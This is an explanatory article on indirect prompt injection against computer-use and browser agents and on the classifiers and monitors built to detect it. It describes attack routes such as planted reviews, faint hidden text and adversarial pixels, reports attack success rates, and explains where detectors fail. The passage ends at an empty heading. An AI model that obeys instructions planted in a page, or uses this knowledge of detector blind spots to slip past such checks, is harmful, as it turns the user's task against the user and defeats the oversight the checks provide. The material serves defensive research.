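# Prompt-injection classifiers for computer-use agents and the limits of detection

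## How injected instructions reach a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and calls to other software (tool calls). A browser agent does the same, but only within a web browser. Both read a lot of material that strangers wrote, such as product pages, reviews, emails and shared documents. An indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short) is a set of instructions that a third party plants in such material to redirect the agent from its user's task. Many products therefore run a classifier, or detector, on what the agent reads. This is a separate model or rule that scores content as containing an injection or not, ideally before the agent acts on it.

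The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a person typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an application that passes outside text to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, so whoever writes the text can steer the application without access to it. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also described delivering instructions by email and inside images. Systems then mostly answered questions, but a computer-use agent can also place an order or send a file.

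### One turn of the agent's loop

The model in a computer-use agent controls the computer through an intermediary program. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as a request for a screenshot, a left click at certain pixel coordinates, or a string to type. The program carries these out on a virtual machine and returns the results, such as an image for a screenshot or a short text like "OK" for a click. The model uses the results to choose its next action, and the loop repeats until it replies without calling a tool. OpenAI's guide describes the same exchange, and Google has the program return the page's current address along with each new screenshot.

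Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one turn as a formula:

*a*ₜ = π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and π is the model. The prompt *p* combines the developer's standing instructions with the user's request, *h*ₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and *x*ₜ is the current screenshot. An attacker who can write on the page controls part of *x*ₜ. Each screenshot joins the history, so an injection the agent ignores at one step is still in the model's input at the next.

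Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular kettle. The agent takes a screenshot of the shop's front page, types the kettle's name into the search box and opens the product page. The next screenshot shows the price, a purchase button and the customer reviews. A rival seller wrote one of those reviews and included a sentence directing shopping agents to a different kettle. The model must now choose its next action based on an input that contains both the user's request and the rival's sentence. If it opens the rival's page instead of clicking the purchase button, the injection has worked, and the next screenshot will show the wrong kettle with a button to buy it.

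### Trusted and untrusted text in one context

The model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are small units of text or image. Developers use role tags to label each part of the sequence as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and they train models to treat tool output as information with no authority to instruct them. A part's position in the sequence doesn't show whether it can be trusted. In Anthropic's interface, a screenshot arrives in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's own request, and only an inner label identifies it as a tool result.

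David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. He concluded that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be, and called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

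In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally represent text according to its role tag. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the tool tag. The probes still identified the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88% across four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%. The probes' output also predicted the agent's behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the injected command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

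The probes cover four models, and larger models may represent roles differently. Models also resist many injections. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, plain injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs for nearly all the tested models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attack patterns, which would give little protection against unfamiliar ones. Either way, separating the user's request from the kettle review is a learned tendency that can fail, which is why checks are added outside the model.

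### Where a check can sit

A check can run at several points in the kettle purchase. If the agent reads the page as text, the review passes through the connecting program before it reaches the model, and a classifier can score it there as tool output. If the agent works from a screenshot, the review arrives as pixels, and the classifier must either judge the image or first extract the words from it. A later check can examine the tool-call arguments, which are the details the agent is about to send to a tool, such as a recipient, an address or the item in the basket. By then the model has read the injection and chosen its action, but the action has not been carried out, so the program can still compare the basket with the user's request.

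Anthropic scans what its computer-use tools return, including screenshots. A flag steers the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user, but does not stop the agent. In Google's loop, a safety system checks the agent's actions and can block them or refer them to the user for confirmation. OpenAI's guide also advises developers to keep users in control of purchases. Anthropic warns that a model can return a batch of clicks and keystrokes that may complete a multistep action within one turn, so the program should ask for confirmation before each action rather than once per turn.

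A check in the wrong place misses the relevant text. According to NVIDIA's documentation, one component of its guardrail software evaluates only the main content field of messages, so it misses the arguments of tool calls, which are in another field. Tool results bypass the input checks altogether. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the manual for a similar feature in its agent-building kit, notes that tool checks cover functions the developer wrote but not the built-in computer tool. Even a check in the right place may not look for injections. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes validation of both calls and results, but only of their structure, such as whether a call names a permitted tool or whether a result answers an earlier call. The rival's review would pass because it is well-formed text.

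These manuals also use the same words in opposite senses. NVIDIA uses "tool input" for what the program returns to the model after running a tool, because it is input to the model, and "tool output" for the model's tool call. OpenAI's "input" guardrail checks the arguments before the tool runs, and its "output" guardrail checks what the tool returns. From here on, "tool output" means what a tool returns into the agent's context, and "tool-call arguments" means what the agent sends to the tool.

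### Who can write where the agent reads

Attackers differ in how much of a page they control. Commenters have the least control, since they can add only what the site lets people post. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker in this position, who can post in a forum, send a chat message or share a file, but cannot change the site's layout, the user's request or the agent's own instructions. Its 864 test cases use replicas of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. When agents started on the page containing the injection, the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) was 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator, 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.2% for the most vulnerable agent. In runs where agents had to navigate to the page themselves, the rate was 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

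An attacker therefore needs only a text box to inject instructions. These rates don't measure the risk of ordinary browsing, because Liao and colleagues deliberately studied cases where the injection matched the user's goal, such as a comment about installing the software the user wanted. Developers have also released newer models since the study.

A seller can usually upload pictures as well as text, and Du and colleagues treat this kind of attacker as a separate category, the malicious content provider. An advertiser buys space on other people's pages, and *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) lists online advertisements among the known routes for injection, along with pop-ups and hidden page elements. The owner of a site controls everything the browser displays. *WebInject* (2025) describes an attack in which the site owner adds code to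 the page's source that changes its pixels as the browser draws it. The attack also requires access to the inner workings of the agent's model, which a commenter on a shopping site would rarely have.

There is a tradeoff between how much of a page an attacker controls and how easily the attacker can reach agents. A site owner can change anything on his own pages but has to attract agents to them, while a reviewer on a busy shopping site can post where agents already visit. Success rates from studies that assume different levels of control are therefore hard to compare, and a high rate for an attacker with full control is weak evidence of what a reviewer could do.

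### Visible text, hidden text and altered pixels

The kettle review is plain text that any shopper could read, but it may go unnoticed because the user doesn't need to watch the agent work. *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 cases on five platforms, also puts its instructions in the visible page. The highest rates at which agents were deceived on any one platform were 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents.

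Attackers can hide text from people in two ways. They can put it in a page's code without the browser displaying it, so that it reaches agents that read the code but not those that work from screenshots. They can also display it so faintly that people overlook it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by the browser company Brave, demonstrated the second method against Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser whose assistant answered questions about screenshots. The assistant read the faint text and treated it as commands. A filter that cleans only the page's text misses such an injection because the words exist only in the image.

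An attacker can also use no words and instead make small changes to pixel values, calculated so that the model produces a chosen action. *WebInject* changes pixels across a whole page, while *MIRAGE* (2026) changes only a bounded region of a trusted site, such as one a seller or advertiser might fill. In the *MIRAGE* evaluation, 30 people saw pairs of screenshots and picked the one that looked malicious. When the other screenshot showed a naive attack, they picked the naive one in 54 of 60 comparisons. This shows that the altered image is less conspicuous than a crude one, but it does not measure how often people would notice it on its own. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* alters an image so that the agent picks it as the best match for the user's own request. The agent follows no planted instruction, so the attack is a borderline case of injection,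 and a text classifier has no words to score.

### Three families of defence and the errors of a classifier

Developers defend agents in three broad ways. They train the model to disregard instructions in tool output, run classifiers over what it reads, and isolate the agent by limiting what untrusted content can influence or what the agent can do. Isolation works whether or not anyone recognises an injection. Anthropic's guide combines all three. The company has trained the model to resist injections, classifiers scan the tool output, and the guide still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions. OpenAI's guide recommends an isolated browser and a list of permitted sites and actions. David C ranks hard limits on the system's actions above attempts to keep malicious content out.

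A classifier can go wrong by passing an injection or by flagging something harmless. Take twenty invented reviews, five of which contain an injection, and a classifier that flags six of the twenty:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected (5) | 4 true positives | 1 false negative (a miss) |
| Harmless (15) | 2 false positives (false alarms) | 13 true negatives |

A classifier might wrongly flag a customer's honest advice to skip this kettle and order the larger one, since that advice is also an instruction about what to buy.

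The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of injected items that the classifier flags: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the remainder: 1 of 5, or 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 2 of 15, about 13%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really contain an injection: 4 of 6, about 67%.
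- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.73.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system flags an item. If a higher threshold flags three of the five injected reviews and none of the harmless ones, the false-positive rate drops to zero and precision rises to 100%, but the miss rate doubles to 40%. A lower threshold might catch all five injections but also flag six harmless reviews, a false-positive rate of 40%. F1 is 0.75 at the high threshold and about 0.63 at the low one, so a developer who went by F1 alone would pick the setting that misses two of the five injections. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, F1 and precision also depend on the proportion of injected items in the sample. Du and colleagues score a collection of harmless screenshots and set the threshold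 for their image measure so that it flags no more than a fixed share of them, which means the miss rate depends on the attacks.

The miss rate differs from the attack success rate because an injection that gets past the classifier still has to persuade the model, and the agent then has to complete the attacker's task. Liao and colleagues found that agents attempted that task in up to 92.5% of cases but completed it less often, and attributed much of the gap to the agents' clumsiness. An agent may also obey an injection that the classifier caught if a flag only prompts the model to check the instruction, as in Anthropic's design.

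## How the classifiers inspect tool outputs and screenshots

Injection classifiers may examine text, pixels or the internal activity of a language model, and only some consider the user's request. They range from under 100 million parameters to the largest commercial models, and a single check can take from 10 milliseconds to 15 seconds.

### Small encoders that score text in segments

Many downloadable detectors are encoders, small language models that convert a passage into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. A final layer turns the numbers into a probability that the passage contains an injection. Developers start with an encoder trained on general text and fine-tune it on passages labelled as injected or harmless. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors, mostly encoders, on the tool outputs of simulated agents. They included Meta's Prompt Guard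 2, whose two versions have 279 million and 71 million parameters, and PIGuard, which has 184 million.

Both accept 512 tokens at a time, roughly 350 to 400 English words, and a product page with its reviews is usually longer. In its documentation, Meta tells developers to split long inputs into 512-token segments and score each one. Liu then used the highest segment score for the whole output. Suppose the kettle page fills six segments. Five contain product details and honest reviews and score 0.06 each, while the one with the rival's sentence scores 0.94. The page scores 0.94 and is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging would give about 0.21, and the page would not be flagged. However, keeping the highest score makes a long harmless page more likely to be flagged than a short one, because each extra segment is another chance of a false alarm.

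Liu followed PIGuard's documented settings and cut the input off after 512 tokens, so a developer has to split a long page to cover all of it. A split can fall in the middle of an injection. Sheltron, a 68-million-parameter detector from 2026, avoids this by using 1,024-token windows that each share 256 tokens with the next. It also accepts a label for the text's source, such as a tool.

An encoder learns to recognise passages like the ones in its training data. PIGuard's published training set contains short prompts as well as full emails, tables and answers to coding questions, some with planted instructions. Liu attributes much of the difference between detectors to whether their training passages looked like tool outputs. Encoders normally score a passage without the user's request as input, so a customer's advice to order the larger kettle gets the same score whether the user asked for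 recommendations or for one particular kettle.

### A general model as judge

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a passage contains an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Perplexity and Purdue University, tested sixteen models this way. The prompt defined prompt injection, gave examples and instructed the model to prefer "safe" unless it found clear malicious intent. Nearly all the models had to return a 0 or a 1 with a short explanation. Their input was one view of the page, without the user's request.

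A verdict of 0 or 1 leaves no threshold to adjust, so a developer can trade misses against false alarms only by rewording the prompt or changing the model. Liu got a graded score out of a judge by asking for a one-word answer and using the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" before it wrote anything:

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 and "No" 0.24, with the remainder spread over other words, the score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The developer can calculate this score only if they can see those probabilities, as they can when the model runs on their own hardware.

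Liu's judges, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also received the user's request. They were prompted to decide whether the tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The answer is clear for the rival's review when the user wants a particular kettle, but if the user had asked which kettle the reviewers recommend, the same sentence could pass as one opinion among many.

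The wording of a judge's prompt also limits what the judge can catch. Liu's prompt mentioned actions and tasks, and told the judge to ignore ordinary requests between people. With this prompt, the Qwen judge missed nearly all injections that only changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. Liu did not try other wordings, so the misses may come from the prompt rather than the model.

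Commercial models can also refuse to classify a page. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to answer on 25 to 30% of the pages that Chen and colleagues gave it. In the HTML view, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of an injection, and developers have to decide whether to count it as a flag.

### Comparing an instruction with the user's task

Harmless tool outputs often contain instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar checker that returns advice to simplify complex sentences. A detector that separates text with instructions from text without them will flag this advice, even though the user wants it followed.

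AlignSentinel compares each input with a higher-priority instruction, which for a tool output is the user's request, and sorts it into one of three classes. A misaligned instruction tries to override the requested task, and an aligned instruction is consistent with it. The third class covers inputs that neither reinforce nor contradict the request, such as plain information. If the user wants the 1.7-litre version of the kettle, a note to select that size before adding the kettle to the basket is aligned. The rival's sentence is misaligned, and a remark that the water boils in three minutes belongs to the third class.

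The classifier uses attention weights from inside a language model. As the model processes each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the result. Each layer has multiple heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. The user's request comes before the tool output in the context, so the weights between the two measure how strongly the output's tokens draw on the request. Jia and colleagues found that attention to the request was weaker, on average, from misaligned text than from the other two classes.

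Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a request of 12 tokens and a review of 60. There are 12 × 60 = 720 pairs of tokens, each with 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights. AlignSentinel has to reduce this block, whose size changes with every review, to a single verdict. One variant, Avg-first, averages the 720 lists into a single list of 1,024 numbers and passes it to a classifier:

*z̄* = (1 ÷ |*x*||*s*|) Σ *z*ᵢⱼ, then *ŷ* = softmax(*f*(*z̄*))

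Here |*x*| and |*s*| are the lengths of the tool output and the request, *z*ᵢⱼ is the list of weights for one pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns the classifier's output into three probabilities that add up to one. The other variant, Enc-first, passes each of the 720 lists through a small neural network before averaging, so an irregularity confined to a few pairs can survive the averaging. Enc-first was the more accurate variant in their tests.

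Jia and colleagues also trained a version with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, which was worse at finding misaligned instructions. They explain that aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar words and produce similar attention patterns, so a detector learns to tell them apart better when the training labels separate them. They generated the examples with GPT-4o for 80 invented agents in eight fields, such as shopping and messaging. Real tool outputs may be less tidy.

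A developer needs access to attention weights to use this method, and commercial model providers generally don't return them. The definition also depends on whether an instruction agrees with the task and ignores who wrote it. In the *RedTeamCUA* cases described earlier, a stranger's comment told the agent how to install the software the user wanted. Such an instruction appears consistent with the request and could plausibly be classified as aligned.

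### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

A language model that checks an attacker's text may follow instructions in it. Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima suggested in a social media post in 2022, uses this weakness to detect injections. The detector prompts a separate language model to repeat a secret key, a random string such as "q7Lm2", and to ignore the text that follows, which is the tool output. The detector passes the output if the reply contains the key and flags it otherwise, because a missing key means the model probably followed something in the output instead.

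The method needs no examples of attacks, but it works only if injections can redirect the detection model. If an ordinary model doesn't follow the rival's sentence, it will repeat the key and the detector will pass the review. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections. The model must still repeat the key when the text is clean, or the detector would flag everything.

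They set up the training as a game between an attacker and the detector, in which each round has two steps:

1. With the detection model fixed, an optimiser revises the injected text so that the detection model still returns the key while the agent's own model carries out the attacker's task.
2. With the injected text fixed, training updates the detection model so that it loses the key on injected text and returns it on clean text.

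Training the detector is a minimax problem in which the attacker chooses injections to maximise the detector's error and training adjusts the detector's parameters to minimise that maximum. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a language model, so the method alternates between the two steps for a preset number of rounds. It assumes the attacker may know everything about the detector except the key, which changes at random.

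DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. For example, an attacker may only want a spam filter to misclassify one email. The attacker can then alter the email without planting any instruction, so the detection model has no injected instruction to follow. Similarly, a flattering but false description could lead a shopping agent to pick the wrong kettle.

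### Text recognition, and SnapGuard

When the agent works from screenshots, a developer can reuse any of these text detectors by extracting the text with optical character recognition (OCR). This discards position, size and colour, so the classifier cannot distinguish a sentence in a customer's review from one in the shop's own checkout notice. OCR can also miss faint text like the text Brave demonstrated, and it returns nothing useful when the attacker alters pixels without adding words.

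Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard to check a screenshot without a large model. It has one branch for the picture and one for the words, and it combines their results into a single risk estimate.

The picture branch converts the screenshot to grey and computes the gradient at each pixel, which measures how sharply brightness changes there. It then takes the variance of the gradient's magnitude *g* over the whole image:

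φ(*x*) = E[*g*²] − (E[*g*])²

E stands for the average over all pixels. In a four-pixel image with gradients of 0, 10, 200 and 190, the mean is 100 and the mean of the squares is 19,050, so φ is 19,050 − 10,000 = 9,050. If the gradients are 40, 50, 60 and 50, φ is 2,550 − 2,500 = 50. Ordinary pages mix flat backgrounds with sharp letters and photographs, so their variance is high. Du and colleagues argue that malicious visual content tends to smooth out this variation, so SnapGuard treats a low value as suspicious.

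The threshold was set at 4,450 so that at most 5% of harmless screenshots would be flagged. Two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 2,672 and 457. These examples illustrate the idea, but four are too few to support it. A plain login page may also score low because it has few edges. A review added to a busy product page changes only a small share of the pixels and should barely change the variance, so the other branch has to detect it.

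The word branch runs OCR on the original screenshot and on a copy with every nearly white pixel (brighter than 240 on a scale of 0 to 255) inverted. For example, grey letters with a brightness of 235 differ by only 20 from a white background of 255. In the copy, the background becomes 0 and the letters stay at 235, so the difference grows to 235. SnapGuard merges the words from both passes and searches them for patterns in four categories: prompts to click or interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions.

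A developer can trace each match to a specific pattern, which is harder with a neural network. But legitimate websites also contain instructions to log in and follow links, and pattern matching does not take the user's task into account.

### Models that judge the image itself

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can classify screenshots the way a text model classifies pages. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prompted GPT-4o to answer "Yes" or "No" for each image. It also tested JailGuard, which makes several altered copies of an image, has a vision-language model describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions diverge too far. The idea is that slight changes to an image stop a finely tuned perturbation from working but leave an ordinary photograph recognizable. A design that needs less computation converts the image to a list of numbers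 with a standard image encoder and trains a simple classifier on them.

A long page becomes illegible when its screenshot is shrunk to the size that any of these models accepts. The screenshot detector in BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of detectors that Chen and colleagues trained, avoids this by scoring the page in pieces. It is a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters and a final layer that outputs a single score. The detector shrinks the whole page to a thumbnail of 512 by 512 pixels and also cuts the page into overlapping tiles, each as wide as the page and 1,536 pixels high. It scores the thumbnail and every tile, then uses the highest score for the page.

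A product page for a kettle that is 6,000 pixels tall needs at least four tiles. Letters 16 pixels high shrink to less than 2 pixels in the thumbnail, so the review is legible only in the tiles. The thumbnail shows the layout of the whole page, where a large pop-up, for example, would stand out.

BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector uses the same base model without the part that processes images. It accepts HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree, the simplified outline of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. It divides the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one and keeps the highest score, much as Prompt Guard 2 does. Each of the three formats has its own threshold.

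### Training on pairs of attacked and clean pages

Chen and colleagues trained both detectors on 29,500 pairs of pages. Most of the injections came from real websites that a deployed browser agent had visited. The team rewrote the page around each injection to remove private information, then made two versions that differ only in whether the injection is present. They trained the text detector on a passage around the injection and the matching passage from the clean page, and the screenshot detector on full screenshots of both versions.

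Training minimises this loss for each pair:

*L* = ½ [BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ Softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

Here *x*⁺ is the attacked page and *x*⁻ is its clean copy. The detector's score *f* is a logit, which can be negative or positive, and 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises a score on the wrong side. For the attacked page it equals ln(1 + *e*^(−*f*)), which is large when the score is low. For the clean page it equals ln(1 + *e*^*f*), which is large when the score is high.
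- Softplus(*u*) equals ln(1 + *e*^*u*). It penalises the detector when the attacked page does not score clearly higher than its clean copy, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens.
- The margin *m* is the gap that the training aims for, and λ sets how much the comparison counts relative to the two separate classifications. The text detector uses *m* = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, and the screenshot detector uses *m* = 0.5 and λ = 0.5.

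Suppose that early in training the text detector gives a score of 1.2 to the kettle page with the rival's review and 0.4 to the clean copy. At a threshold of 0 it would flag both, and the flag on the clean copy would be a false alarm.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | ln(1 + *e*^(−1.2)) | 0.263 |
| Clean page | ln(1 + *e*^0.4) | 0.913 |
| Half the sum of the two | ½ × (0.263 + 0.913) | 0.588 |
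| Comparison | 0.75 × ln(1 + *e*^(0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4)) | 0.416 |
| Total loss | 0.588 + 0.416 | 1.004 |

Most of the classification loss comes from the clean page, so training will mainly push that page's score down. The gap of 0.8 already exceeds the margin, but the comparison still adds 0.416 because Softplus never reaches zero. If later training moves the scores to 2.0 and −1.0, the total loss falls to about 0.28.

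The classification terms have to put scores from different pages on a common scale, because in use the detector gets one page without a clean copy to compare it with. With the comparison alone, a detector could score the attacked page 11 and the clean one 10, and no fixed threshold would then work across pages.

Pairing matters because attacked and clean pages from separate sources usually differ in other ways. If most of the attacked pages were forum threads and most of the clean ones news articles, a detector could achieve a low loss by recognising forums. It would flag harmless threads and pass injected news articles. With pairs, every forum thread appears once in each class. A detector that relies only on the topic must give both copies the same score, so its loss can't fall below about 1.42 (0.693 for the classification terms plus 0.731 for the comparison). It can do better only by responding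 to the injected passage. Both copies also contain the same harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text, so the detector can't use those to tell them apart.

Pairing does not remove every shortcut, since the detector can use anything that sets the inserted passage apart from the page. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to treat any passage in a different language from the page as suspicious.

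Other models also helped select the training examples. An existing classifier and a set of text patterns picked out candidate pages, and three commercial models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection. A page needed four of the six votes to be kept. An attack that these filters failed to recognise was unlikely to enter the training set.

### Checks on tool calls and on the run of actions

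Other checks look at what the agent does after reading the content. ShieldAgent compares each proposed action with a set of explicit safety rules before the agent acts. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) monitors the replies the agent has written since the start of the task, but not screenshots or the tool-call arguments themselves. At each step, it converts all replies so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, which a linear formula fitted on 196 labelled runs reduces to one number, *z*. The risk score is σ(|*z* − *c*₀| − |*z* − *c*₁|), where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the average values of *z* for safe and unsafe runs and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If *c*₀ is 0 and *c*₁ is 4, a run at *z* = 3 scores 0.88, which exceeds the alert threshold of 0.6. After an alert, a vision-language model proposes the next action. With ProjGuard, 3% of runs were unsafe, compared with 2% when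 a model judged every step, and the average number of model calls per task fell from 708 to 6. The time spent in model calls fell much less, from 90 to 75 seconds per step. The reported token counts come to only about 50 per call, which seems too low for calls that include screenshots, so the relative saving is more credible than the absolute token counts. The test runs were also variations on the same 50 tasks as the runs used for fitting. The monitor would miss an injection that leaves no trace in the agent's replies.

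### Time and cost

Du and colleagues timed several detectors on screenshots, or on the text recovered from them, and Chen and colleagues timed their own detectors on full pages:

| Detector | What it examines | Time per item | Resources | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Extracted text | 0.01 s | 1.2 GB of GPU memory | Du and colleagues |
| Known-answer detection | Extracted text | 0.48 s | 16.1 GB of GPU memory | Du and colleagues |
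| DataSentinel | Extracted text | 0.66 s | 7.4 GB of GPU memory | Du and colleagues |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 1.81 s | No GPU | Du and colleagues |
| JailGuard | Screenshot | 6.12 s | 13.8 GB of GPU memory | Du and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as judge | Screenshot | 14.50 s | Commercial service | Du and colleagues |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, text | Full page | 0.08–0.21 s | One GPU | Chen and colleagues |
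| BrowseSafe-Guard, image | Full-page screenshot | 0.18 s (median) | GPU | Chen and colleagues |

The two studies used different hardware and inputs, so small differences between their figures mean little. The times for extracted text also exclude the time spent extracting it. Du and colleagues used DeepSeek-OCR, a large recognition model, which took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot. SnapGuard uses the much lighter Tesseract program, but text recognition still accounts for 99% of its running time. The choice of OCR program can therefore affect speed far more than the choice of text classifier.

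These delays add up because an agent may take a new screenshot at every step. Over a 30-step task, BrowseSafe-Guard's image detector would add about 5 seconds, SnapGuard 54 seconds and GPT-4o more than 7 minutes. Du and colleagues cite research on conversational agents in which delays of more than 4 seconds noticeably worsened users' experience. A developer could hide some of the delay by running the check while the agent's model plans its next action, as long as the program holds that action until the check finishes.

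Prices differ even more than times. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented GPU, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading commercial models used as judges, which is roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much. At the measured speeds, the GPU processes 1,000 pages in one to four minutes, so a developer with little traffic would also pay for idle GPU time, which reduces the advantage.

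### What follows a flag

A flag protects the user only if the program acts on it, and every possible response causes problems when the flag is wrong. One response is to drop the flagged content. In one of the simulated tasks that Liu replayed, a user asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation, and PIGuard gives it the highest possible injection score. If the program drops that line, the agent has no confirmation that the password changed, and may try again or give up.

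The program can instead replace the content with a notice telling the agent that something was blocked. Chen and colleagues tested this with BrowseSafe-Guard in front of a Gemini model on 1,024 tasks. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and with no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The drop is almost as large as the share of pages flagged, which suggests that the agent could rarely finish a task after a page was blocked. Losing one page might matter less on a task that draws on several.

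A more selective response is to remove only the injected passage. Du and colleagues describe PromptArmor, a tool that uses a language model to do this. The user would still see the kettle's price and the honest reviews. But the tool has to find the exact boundaries of the injection, and any injected text it misses reaches the agent.

Warning the model, as Anthropic does, keeps all the content and disrupts the task least when the flag is wrong, because the agent can check the instruction and carry on. But the protection then depends on the same model that the injection targets. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working on a page, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it in a separate test. This shows that a model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. It doesn't show that warnings fail, because the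 models received no warning during the task.

Asking the user brings in someone who knows the task. But the user needs to see the flagged passage to decide, and having to be available defeats part of the purpose of delegating the work. If most of the questions are false alarms, users may start approving without reading.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues propose the strictest response, which is to stop the task or leave the website whenever any text or image is flagged. A single false alarm then ends the user's task and can leave it half done.

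Attackers can also exploit a classifier's power to block content or stop the task. A rival seller could keep shopping agents away from the kettle by posting a crude injection on its page that every classifier recognises, without persuading any of the agents. In Chen and colleagues' test, 14 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent reached their goal even though the detector had blocked the page, and some of these aimed only to disrupt the user's task.

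## What probability and theory say about error rates

The harm from wrong flags depends on how often they occur. Their frequency depends not only on the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, but also on how rare injections are and how many screens the agent reads in a task. Similarly, misses depend on how many times an attacker tries.

### Rare attacks make most alarms false

Suppose that one screen in 10,000 contains an injection (an assumed figure), and that a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million screens would then produce these counts:

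| | Screens | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Precision is 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. In general, with *b* for the share of screens that contain an injection, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 1.0% even if the classifier caught all 100 injections. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one harmless screen in 10,500. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits this argument to Stefan Axelsson, who made it in 2000 about systems that detect intrusions by looking for abnormal behaviour.

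These are averages, so they hold even if the screens are not independent. Correlation changes where the false alarms fall. If the help text on one popular site always triggers the classifier, that site could account for most of the 9,999.

A flag is still informative, because a flagged screen is 94 times as likely as an average one to contain an injection. But the classifier raises about 105 false alarms for each injection it catches. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only makes the agent check an instruction, but not if it ends the task.

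A developer can improve precision by running a second classifier on the flagged screens. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 90 injections and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 47%. Two classifiers trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms. A developer can also scan only the screens with text that strangers can write. If those are a tenth of all screens and contain all the injections, precision with a single classifier rises to about 9%.

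### False alarms add up over a task

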